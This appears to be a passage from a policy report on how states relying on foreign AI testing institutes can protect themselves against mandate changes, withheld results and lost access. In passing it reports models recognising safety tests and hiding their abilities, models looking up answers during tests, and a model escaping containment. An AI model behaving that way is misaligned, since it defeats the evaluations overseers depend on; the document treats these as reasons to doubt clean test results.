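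A statute would probably help to protect an institute from political influence, but only to a limited extent. In 2013 the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulatory agencies across countries and found that those with more formal independence also tended to have more in practice. Transformer expects that putting the US centre into law would help to insulate it from political influence. However, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term by law, and President Trump still dismissed one in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak job figures. He called the figures rigged and offered no evidence. Rost gave the US Food and Drug Administration, which has extensive legal powers, the top rating for accountability but rated its resilience no higher than the UK institute's.

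Some political control is also proper. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Ministers made a decision of this kind when they gave the UK institute work on child abuse images and put bias outside its focus. But they should have no say in whether a particular model failed a test. For a state that relies on the institute, ministers' decisions about which risks to accept are still a problem, because its citizens are not represented in that Parliament.

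### Five ways an institute can fail a relying state

The second premise conflates several different failures. An institute can drop a risk from its scope, lose access to a model, withhold its results, distort them, or close abruptly.

| Failure | What has happened so far | What a relying state would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped scope | The UK institute and bias, 2025 | A public announcement |
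| Lost access | The UK institute and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Nothing, until the press or a minister reveals it |
| Withheld results | The US centre's reports on American models, since June 2026 | A missing report, if it was expecting one |
| Distorted results | No known case | Nothing, unless somebody repeats the test |
| Abrupt closure | No case, though the US institute seemed close to it in early 2025 | The closure itself |

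Of the three failures so far, only the first was a change of mandate. The UK institute's mandate did not change between August and September 2026, but it still missed Mythos 5.1. The US centre still had the six tasks Lutnick had assigned it a year earlier when officials told it to stop publishing. A state that watches only for new names and mission statements would have overlooked these last two failures, which deprived it of the most evidence about American models.

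Lost access is particularly hard to notice because, as Rost pointed out in April 2026, no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to share a model before release.

Distortion is the only one of the five that makes a published finding wrong. The others leave a state's existing findings as reliable as before, although the models they describe will soon be out of date. Closure is the easiest to cope with in one respect, because when a closed institute publishes nothing, nobody takes that as evidence that it found no problems.

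### What silence is worth

A state can easily make that mistake with an institute that is still open. Suppose a health ministry hears about a new model only if a foreign institute finds something wrong with it. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous and that the institute's test flags 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Somebody then withholds a share *s* of these adverse findings, choosing them at random.

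Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless models and passes the other 855. The ministry hears nothing about the 20 dangerous models that the test missed, nor about the 80 × *s* whose findings somebody withheld. It also hears nothing about 855 + 45 × *s* harmless ones. When the ministry has heard nothing about a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is therefore:

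(20 + 80*s*) ÷ (875 + 125*s*)

| Share of adverse findings withheld | Dangerous models the ministry hears nothing about | All models it hears nothing about | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Half (*s* = ½) | 60 | 937.5 | 6.4% |
| All (*s* = 1) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

If the institute withholds nothing, its silence lowers the ministry's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to 2.3%. The estimate stays at 10% if the institute withholds everything, because it would then be silent whether or not it had found the danger. The estimate also stays at 10% if the institute has dropped this danger from its scope or lost access to the model, because it can't flag a danger it never tested for.

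A ministry is worst off if it still assumes the institute withholds no adverse findings (*s* = 0) when it now withholds all of them (*s* = 1). The ministry then believes the chance of danger is 2.3% when it is more than four times as high. If its rule is to let hospitals use a model only when the chance of danger is below 5%, it would start breaking that rule unknowingly once the institute withheld about a third of its adverse findings. A ministry that knows the findings are being withheld can at least run a few tests, restrict the model to low-risk uses or wait.

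In practice the ministry can't know *s*, but it can still estimate the risk. If it thinks the institute is equally likely to publish everything or nothing, it should set *s* to the average, one half, which gives a 6.4% chance that the model is dangerous.

Secrecy does less damage to the adverse findings that still reach the ministry. Of every 125 models that the test flags, 80 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 64% chance of being dangerous. Withholding findings at random doesn't change that chance, no matter how many are withheld. But distortion does. If political pressure led testers to flag 20% of a rival country's harmless models instead of 5%, they would flag 180 harmless models along with the 80 dangerous ones, and the chance would fall to 31%. The ministry would then reject many harmless foreign models.

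An institute can also have a different *s* for each country's models, as the US centre seems to have had for Chinese and American models since June 2026. If a Chinese model has a published weakness and an American model has none, the difference may come from how the institute discloses its findings on each country's models. A ministry comparing the two should therefore give little weight to the lack of published weaknesses in the American model.

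### Can a relying state see or influence the change?

The third premise is about half true. The British and American governments publicly announced their institutes' new names and mandates, so any embassy could have read about them. But the instruction to stop publishing became known through unnamed sources.

If an institute reports no adverse findings for long enough, a state can sometimes infer that something has changed. In the example, an institute that publishes everything reports an adverse finding on one model in eight. The chance that it would find nothing wrong with 20 models in a row is 0.875 to the power of 20, or about 7%. After such a run, the ministry should suspect that somebody is withholding findings or that the tests have stopped. But by then it may have let all 20 models into its hospitals, and on these figures about two of them would be dangerous.

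Official statisticians announce in advance the day on which they will publish each inflation or employment figure, so people notice right away if one is withheld. Neither AI institute is known to publish a calendar of the models it will report on.

States have little influence over a foreign institute, even when they work with it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the International Network's three joint tests. It distinguishes authority over an evaluation's framework, such as deciding what counts as harm and how to score the answers, from authority over its content, such as writing tasks or supplying a language. In all three tests, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

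Kenya's role shows how much influence a smaller member can have. In the second exercise, its staff marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which added risks that matter in Kenya to the test. But the lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to spot its mistakes had the least control over it.

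A country's wealth doesn't fully explain how much control it had over the exercises. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada, a rich country, ran a model in any of the three, while Australia ran its own tests in two. They can't tell from the documents whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. The exercises were shared projects with a common plan, but there is no sign that any other country had a say in the British decision on bias or in Lutnick's six tasks, so the sceptic is right about influence.

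### A security mandate may improve the most important tests

Defenders of the new mandates can reply that narrowing an institute's focus may improve its work. Defence and intelligence agencies have much of the secret knowledge needed for tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and their staff can work more easily with an institute whose official purpose is security. An institute that concentrates on fewer risks can also test each more thoroughly.

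The UK institute's record supports this. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) used figures from the institute's cyber tests to tell Parliament on 7 September how fast frontier models were advancing. The institute has also kept working on loss of control, so the security label did not limit its work to misuse by criminals and spies.

But a security mandate also brings secrecy, and a foreign government may lose more from the secrecy than it gains from the better test. Suppose that help from intelligence agencies raises the share of dangerous models that the test flags from 80% to 95%, but officials begin to withhold half of the adverse findings. The institute's own government sees all the results, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous falls from 2.3% to 0.6%. For a foreign ministry that has heard of no adverse finding about a model, the chance that the model is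 dangerous rises from 2.3% to 5.6%.

This reply therefore works better for the British institute, which kept publishing after its change of mandate, than for the US centre.

### What outsiders can check

A second reply is that scientific findings don't depend on trust in the people who produce them. If an institute publishes its methods, anyone can repeat the test. Rost regards Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, as a partial safeguard because it would survive if the institute changed or closed.

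This kind of check has worked for official statistics. In early 2007 Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and many economists soon stopped believing the official inflation rate. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and calculated inflation independently. His figures were close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but nearly three times as high in Argentina. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data.

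Cavallo could do this because supermarket prices are public. AI models that are on sale or that anyone can download are public too, but unreleased models, versions with weakened safeguards and classified benchmarks are not. States need the institutes most for these non-public cases.

Checking also takes expertise. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about the police, supports central testing because expertise is scarce, but warns that the central body "risks becoming the only body positioned to evaluate those evaluations". It argues that such a body needs independence from the government as well as from the companies, because officials who have promised productivity gains have a stake in a good result. A country without testers has an extreme form of this problem because it can read the British institute's methods but can't tell whether they are good.

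Repeating a test won't reveal every mistake either, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with close to 80% accuracy. If dangerous models in the example hid their abilities so well that the test flagged only 40% of them, a model with no adverse finding would have a 6.6% chance of being dangerous, even if the institute published everything. That is slightly higher than the chance when the institute withholds half of the findings. An honest second team using the same test would make the same mistake, so political interference is only one reason to doubt a clean result.

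### Other testers have the same problem

The sceptic's argument also applies to any institute a relying state might build, because that state's ministers could narrow the mandate, cut the budget or dismiss the director. If a government's power to do this made every finding unreliable, no country could rely on its own labour statistics.

Still, a government can order its own institute to test a particular risk, read its unpublished results, and find out immediately if a developer has refused access. These advantages may make even a much weaker test worth having. Suppose the ministry's own testers flag only half of the dangerous models but tell the ministry everything. When they report nothing, the chance that a model is dangerous is 5.5%. The ministry would be no better off with a foreign institute that flags 80% of dangerous models but withholds about two-fifths of its adverse findings.

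Private testers avoid some political pressure but face other kinds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling suggesting that Americans prefer independent experts to direct government testing. It also argues that private auditors can pay more and expand faster than an agency. But they need companies to give them access, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside testers usually work by invitation or for a fee, on terms the company controls. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, and disputes have already begun over what those evaluators may publish.

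Charitable funding doesn't guarantee neutrality either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for monitoring loss of control, points out that charitable donors to AI safety are mostly in the United States, with a smaller group in Britain, and have their own assumptions about how soon AI will become dangerous. A state that turned to testers with this funding to escape American and British politics might still depend on American and British priorities.

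### Has anyone distorted a result?

The last reply is that the most serious of the five failures may never have happened. Nobody has publicly shown that either institute altered a finding for political reasons. The US centre has published results that were awkward for American companies, including signs that OpenAI's models had looked up answers during tests. The UK institute reported its own failure to contain a model, and Narayan told Parliament about it along with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

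Officials may also have little need to distort results, because they can ignore a finding or stop its publication, which is less risky than falsifying it. According to Transformer, the US centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the government took them offline in June, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders close to the president made among themselves.

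But the clean record deserves the same caution as an institute's silence about a model. The temptation to distort is probably greatest when a test embarrasses a powerful American company, and since June 2026 the US centre has published almost nothing about American models that an outsider could check. In Argentina, distortion was discovered because somebody had independent figures to compare with the official ones. The UK institute could have provided independent results for unreleased American models, but its access to them now depends partly on the same White House.

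Pressure to soften a finding can come from developers as well as politicians. Adan and colleagues cite research on how scientists who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid results that could jeopardize their future access. Both institutes depend on developers in this way, and did so under their original mandates. The UK institute's testers may remember missing Mythos 5.1, whatever the reason, the next time they have an embarrassing result about an Anthropic model.

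## How can a relying state protect itself against a change of course abroad?

In April 2025 the US came within hours of letting the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme lapse. Governments and companies worldwide use this catalogue of software flaws. The episode is the best recent precedent for a state that relies on a foreign AI institute, although the CVE programme and an AI institute differ in one important way.

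### The CVE contract

Since 1999 the programme has assigned numbers to publicly known software flaws, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the "Log4Shell" flaw of 2021. Software makers, scanning tools and government cyber agencies can then use the same number for the same flaw. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

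That week a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the programme's board that the contract would expire on Wednesday 16 April, according to eSecurity Planet (2025). The news became public on the Tuesday and alarmed people across the industry. CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025).

The contract was worth $57.8 million and already included an option to extend it to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). CISA only had to use the option, but users in other countries could not tell whether it would. The next day, MITRE called the catalogue a "global resource" in a statement carried by Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Although the catalogue had users around the world,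 a single government was paying for it.

Some CVE board members launched a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to keep the programme stable and independent (Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year*, 2025). Private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a European vulnerability database, according to a summary of CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

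A 2022 EU directive had already required ENISA to build the European vulnerability database, which is why it could open in May 2025, four weeks after the CVE scare. The database also draws on CVE records, so Europe gained a second catalogue that still partly depends on the first.

The programme's funding is now more secure. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and unnamed sources told CSO Online that the money had moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. But even board members have not seen the contract's terms. In autumn 2026 MITRE still ran the programme and CISA still sponsored it, according to MITRE's page *Contacting the CVE Program*.

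CISA has since turned to the quality of the records as the number of reported flaws surges. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical of the agency's September plan, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement.

### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

Governments that used the CVE catalogue were in much the same position as those that read the US centre's reports. They had no contract with the agency that funded it and no say in the agency's decision, and they learned from the news that the service was under threat.

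But American companies needed the catalogue as much as anyone, so the alarm came from people officials in Washington had good reason to listen to. The halt to the US centre's reports on American models did not threaten American industry in the same way, and it continued despite objections from two members of Congress.

The more important difference is that flaw records are public, while an unreleased AI model belongs to its developer. If the programme had closed, every existing record would have remained available to copy, and software makers could have kept announcing flaws in their own products. The EU did not need CISA's permission to build a second catalogue. But another country could build an AI institute as good as the British one and still be unable to test a model before release if the developer, or the developer's government, refused access.

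### What a state can keep

A relying state can therefore copy or rebuild some of what it gets from the institutes, but not all of it.

| What the state has | After a change of course abroad | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, and tests written for it | The state's copy keeps working | Years, if somebody maintains it |
| Published methods | Still available | Until models outgrow them |
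| Trained staff | Stay, unless a company hires them away | Years |
| Archived reports | Stay, if the state saved them | Months for a finding, longer for a trend |
| A partner's early access to models | Can stop at once | No use once it stops |
| Results received in confidence | No new ones arrive | Months |

Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, is the most useful item in the first group. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure the model follows to attempt them (including any software tools it may use), and a scorer that marks the results. Testers can run the same test on another model by changing one setting. They can also replace one part of a test. A team in Nairobi, for example, could swap English questions for Kiswahili ones, though it would have to check that the scorer still marked the answers properly. Inspect logs each run, so another team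 can later see why a model passed or failed.

If the UK stopped maintaining Inspect, several organisations would have a reason to take over, because independent evaluators, including some in the US, also use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

A copy that nobody maintains would slowly become useless, though, because developers keep changing how outside software connects to their models. Public test questions also lose their value once they are in new models' training data. A state that downloads Inspect does not get everything the British testers use with it, such as their questions about biological weapons, which the institute has good reason not to publish.

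A state's cheapest precaution is to save each report on the day it appears. It will then still have a copy if officials later delete the original, as the US Commerce Department did with its web pages about agreements with developers.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the US

A state needs promises to cover the things it can't copy. The existing memoranda on AI testing commit their signatories to little, but governments have written much stronger terms for other products.

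The European Community, then the EU's trading arm, and the United States signed an *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* on 18 May 1998. It took effect that December and has no end date, according to the record published with the *Agreement on mutual recognition* (1999) in the EU's Official Journal. It covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, pleasure boats, drug manufacturing and medical devices. Each side accepts the results of laboratories and inspectors that the other has chosen and both have listed. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, is one of the two American authorities that choose the laboratories for telecommunications equipment.

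A laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules. For example, if an American company wants to sell a radio in France, a laboratory in Ohio can check it against European requirements, and the French authorities accept the result.

Article 8 covers what happens when one side loses confidence in a laboratory:

1. The doubting side notifies the other in writing and justifies its doubts "in an objective and reasoned manner".
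2. The laboratory gets prompt notice and a chance to refute the complaint or fix the problem.
3. A joint committee for that type of product has ten days from the notice to settle the matter.
4. If it fails, the main joint committee, which must be unanimous, has another ten days.
5. If there is still no decision, the laboratory "shall be suspended upon the request of the contesting Party".

A deadlock therefore favours the side with doubts, which can stop accepting a laboratory's results after about 20 days. It must still accept results from before the suspension unless its regulator decides otherwise, for example on health or safety grounds. Permanent removal is harder, because the laboratory stays on the list if the other side defends the laboratory's competence. The committees can, however, order a joint check.

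Under Article 16, either side can also suspend its duties for a whole type of product if the other "fails to maintain legal and regulatory authorities capable of implementing" the agreement. A similar clause for AI could apply when a government closes its institute or takes away the institute's power to share results.

Other articles require 60 days' notice of relevant changes in the law, prompt notice of any change to the listed laboratories, and six months' notice to end the agreement. The agreement also binds officials in each country. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, amended its regulations to carry out its part (FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports*, 1998).

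The two sides had a 24-month trial for telecommunications equipment, in which each examined the other's test reports before it had to accept them. Building trust this way can take much longer. The two sides never completed the trial for drug factory inspections, and a revised arrangement took effect only in 2017.

### Which terms would suit AI testing?

A notice clause copied from the 1998 one would give a relying state 60 days' warning of a new mandate. That would have helped when the UK institute shifted its work away from bias, but not when American reports stopped or Britain lost early access to a model, because neither was a change of mandate. A useful clause would also cover orders to stop publishing and the loss of access to a particular model. The institute may get no warning of these itself, so it can realistically promise only to tell partners within a few days.

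Developers' contracts and secrecy laws make it hard for a relying state to get full test results. The 1998 agreement lets the two governments exchange trade secrets but forbids either to publish them, and an agreement on AI could do the same. If that is too much to ask, the state could ask to be notified whenever the institute has tested a model but is withholding the result.

Even this may be hard to get, because the notice can reveal the result. If an institute withholds only adverse findings, "result withheld" means that the model failed. In the earlier invented example, where one model in ten is dangerous, the notice would mean a 64% chance of danger. Officials would soon realise this and either refuse to send notices or withhold some harmless results as cover. A list of the models tested, without results, would reveal less and still be useful. From such a list, foreign officials would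 have learned in September 2026 that the UK institute had not tested Mythos 5.1.

A state that relies on Britain should not expect to get American findings through it. Under Article 19 of the 1998 agreement, neither side has to accept results from a third country just because the other side does. An AI agreement would probably have a similar limit, and the British institute might need American permission to share American findings.

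A state could decide that a clean finding about an AI model expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model. The 1998 agreement sets no general expiry date for test results, which makes sense for a telephone that stays the same after it leaves the factory. But an AI developer may change a model's safeguards, and users find new ways around them. If a ministry accepted a finding in January 2026 and the institute stopped publishing in June, the ministry would have to look at the model again in July, even if nobody there had noticed that the institute had stopped.

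An adverse finding should not lapse in the same way. It should stand until somebody shows that the developer has fixed the problem.

A relying state has no duty to accept a foreign AI evaluation, so it can stop without a treaty procedure. But officials tend to keep using a familiar source, so the state needs its own rule for when to stop. The rule could follow the 1998 timetable. An official would raise a doubt in writing, and the ministry would stop counting the institute's clean results unless the institute answered within 20 days.

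Reviewing a secret result is harder. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centres to check the American government's classified standards for frontier models, and names a MITRE centre as one candidate. If the US adopted this idea, allied governments could ask such a centre to confirm that a test was sound without seeing the result themselves.

In 1998 both sides were large exporters, so each could hurt the other by refusing to accept its results. A small state has no such leverage over the US or UK. It can write expiry dates and a suspension rule into its own regulations right away, but it has to negotiate for notice and results, perhaps together with other members of the International Network.

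### What would a US law change?

Several bills in Congress would give the US centre a basis in statute, but laws about access to models in Britain would be a separate matter.

Four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026, MeriTalk reported. An earlier version cleared committee in 2024. The new bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists it only as introduced. The bill would require reports and audits by government watchdogs, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If those reports were public, foreign governments could use them to learn what the centre had stopped doing.

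In the House, Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act would also establish the centre in law. So would the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. That could make the draft harder to pass.

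Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has moved furthest of the four bills. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call. None of the four appears to have reached a floor vote. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The Obernolte bill is also the easiest to judge, because its text is detailed. The table follows the 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The sponsors prepared a revised draft a few days later, and parts of it may differ.

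| What a relying state would want | What the bill offers |
|---|---|
| A centre that continues to exist | A centre inside NIST, under a new name, for five years |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Published findings | The director "may" publish evaluations |
| Findings shared in confidence | The director "may" share information with similar institutes, except in adversary countries |
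| A director who can resist pressure | The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, with no fixed term |
| Enough money | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress then votes to spend it |

If the bill became law, a Commerce Secretary could no longer close the centre just by announcing it. The director would have a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy, which might have stopped officials from leaving the centre out of the June executive order. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre a duty to oppose foreign regulation. The bill leaves out that duty but does not forbid the work.

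But the bill would not have prevented the halt to publication. It makes publication optional, and a Secretary who can replace the director can influence whether the director publishes. The centre would also need developers' consent to publish information that came from them. If a test score counts as the developer's information, a company might be able to veto much of a report on its own model.

The clause on foreign institutes is more promising, because it would give the director clear legal authority to share information and exchange staff with them. The bill bars American governments from using information from developers to regulate them, but does not mention foreign governments. If the director shared that information with a foreign regulator, the regulator might therefore be free to act on it. Developers would probably ask the centre to prevent this in its agreements with them.

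Congress could require the director to publish each evaluation within a fixed time or publicly announce the decision to withhold it. This small change in wording would help relying states more than the rest of the bill. Allied embassies could ask for it while the next Congress is drafting legislation.

The CVE programme shows why officials may resist such detail. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that in June 2026 supporters planned to write CISA's role into the annual defence bill. By August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, officials were warning against rules that could make it harder for the programme to adapt. This concern is fair for AI testing too, because if a 2023 law had listed every risk to test for, it might have missed some that matter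 now. A duty to disclose is less likely to become outdated, because it applies to whatever the centre tests.

### What a small state can afford

Even Australia's small institute costs a little over A$7 million a year, which is more than many governments would spend. Several of the measures above cost far less.

| Measure | Whose consent it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving every published report | Nobody's | A few hours of staff time a month |
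| Expiry dates and a suspension rule | Nobody's | Repeated reviews, and delays in using some good models |
| Testing models already on sale, using Inspect | Usually nobody's | A few testers, and fees for using the models |
| Notice of changes and a list of tested models | The partner government's | Diplomats' time |
| Confidential results | The partner government's, and often the developer's | Secure systems and cleared staff |
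| Early access of its own | The developer's, and in practice perhaps Washington's | Specialist testers, computing power and security |

A small state can afford the first two measures alone, and most can probably afford the third. The testers don't have to match the British institute to be worth paying for. Return to the invented example, and suppose that the state's own team flags half of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. If neither the team nor the foreign institute reports a problem, the chance that a model is dangerous is:

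| Adverse findings the foreign institute withholds | Without the state's own team | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Half | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| All | 10% | 5.5% |

The team roughly halves the danger in each case, and it helps most when the foreign institute has stopped reporting. These figures assume the two teams make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same tests from Inspect, they will tend to miss the same models. A small team would therefore do better to write some of its own tests, starting with local languages and the services its government uses.

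Neighbouring states could share a team, since the same hospital assistant may be on sale in all of them. Very small countries could then afford one, but each state would again depend on a body it does not fully control.

A state can also wait before using new models. If its hospitals may not use a new model until, say, three months after launch, outsiders will have had time to test the public version and report problems. Patients lose the benefits of the model in the meantime. Waiting also does not protect the hospitals from criminals, who can use the model from the day it goes on sale.
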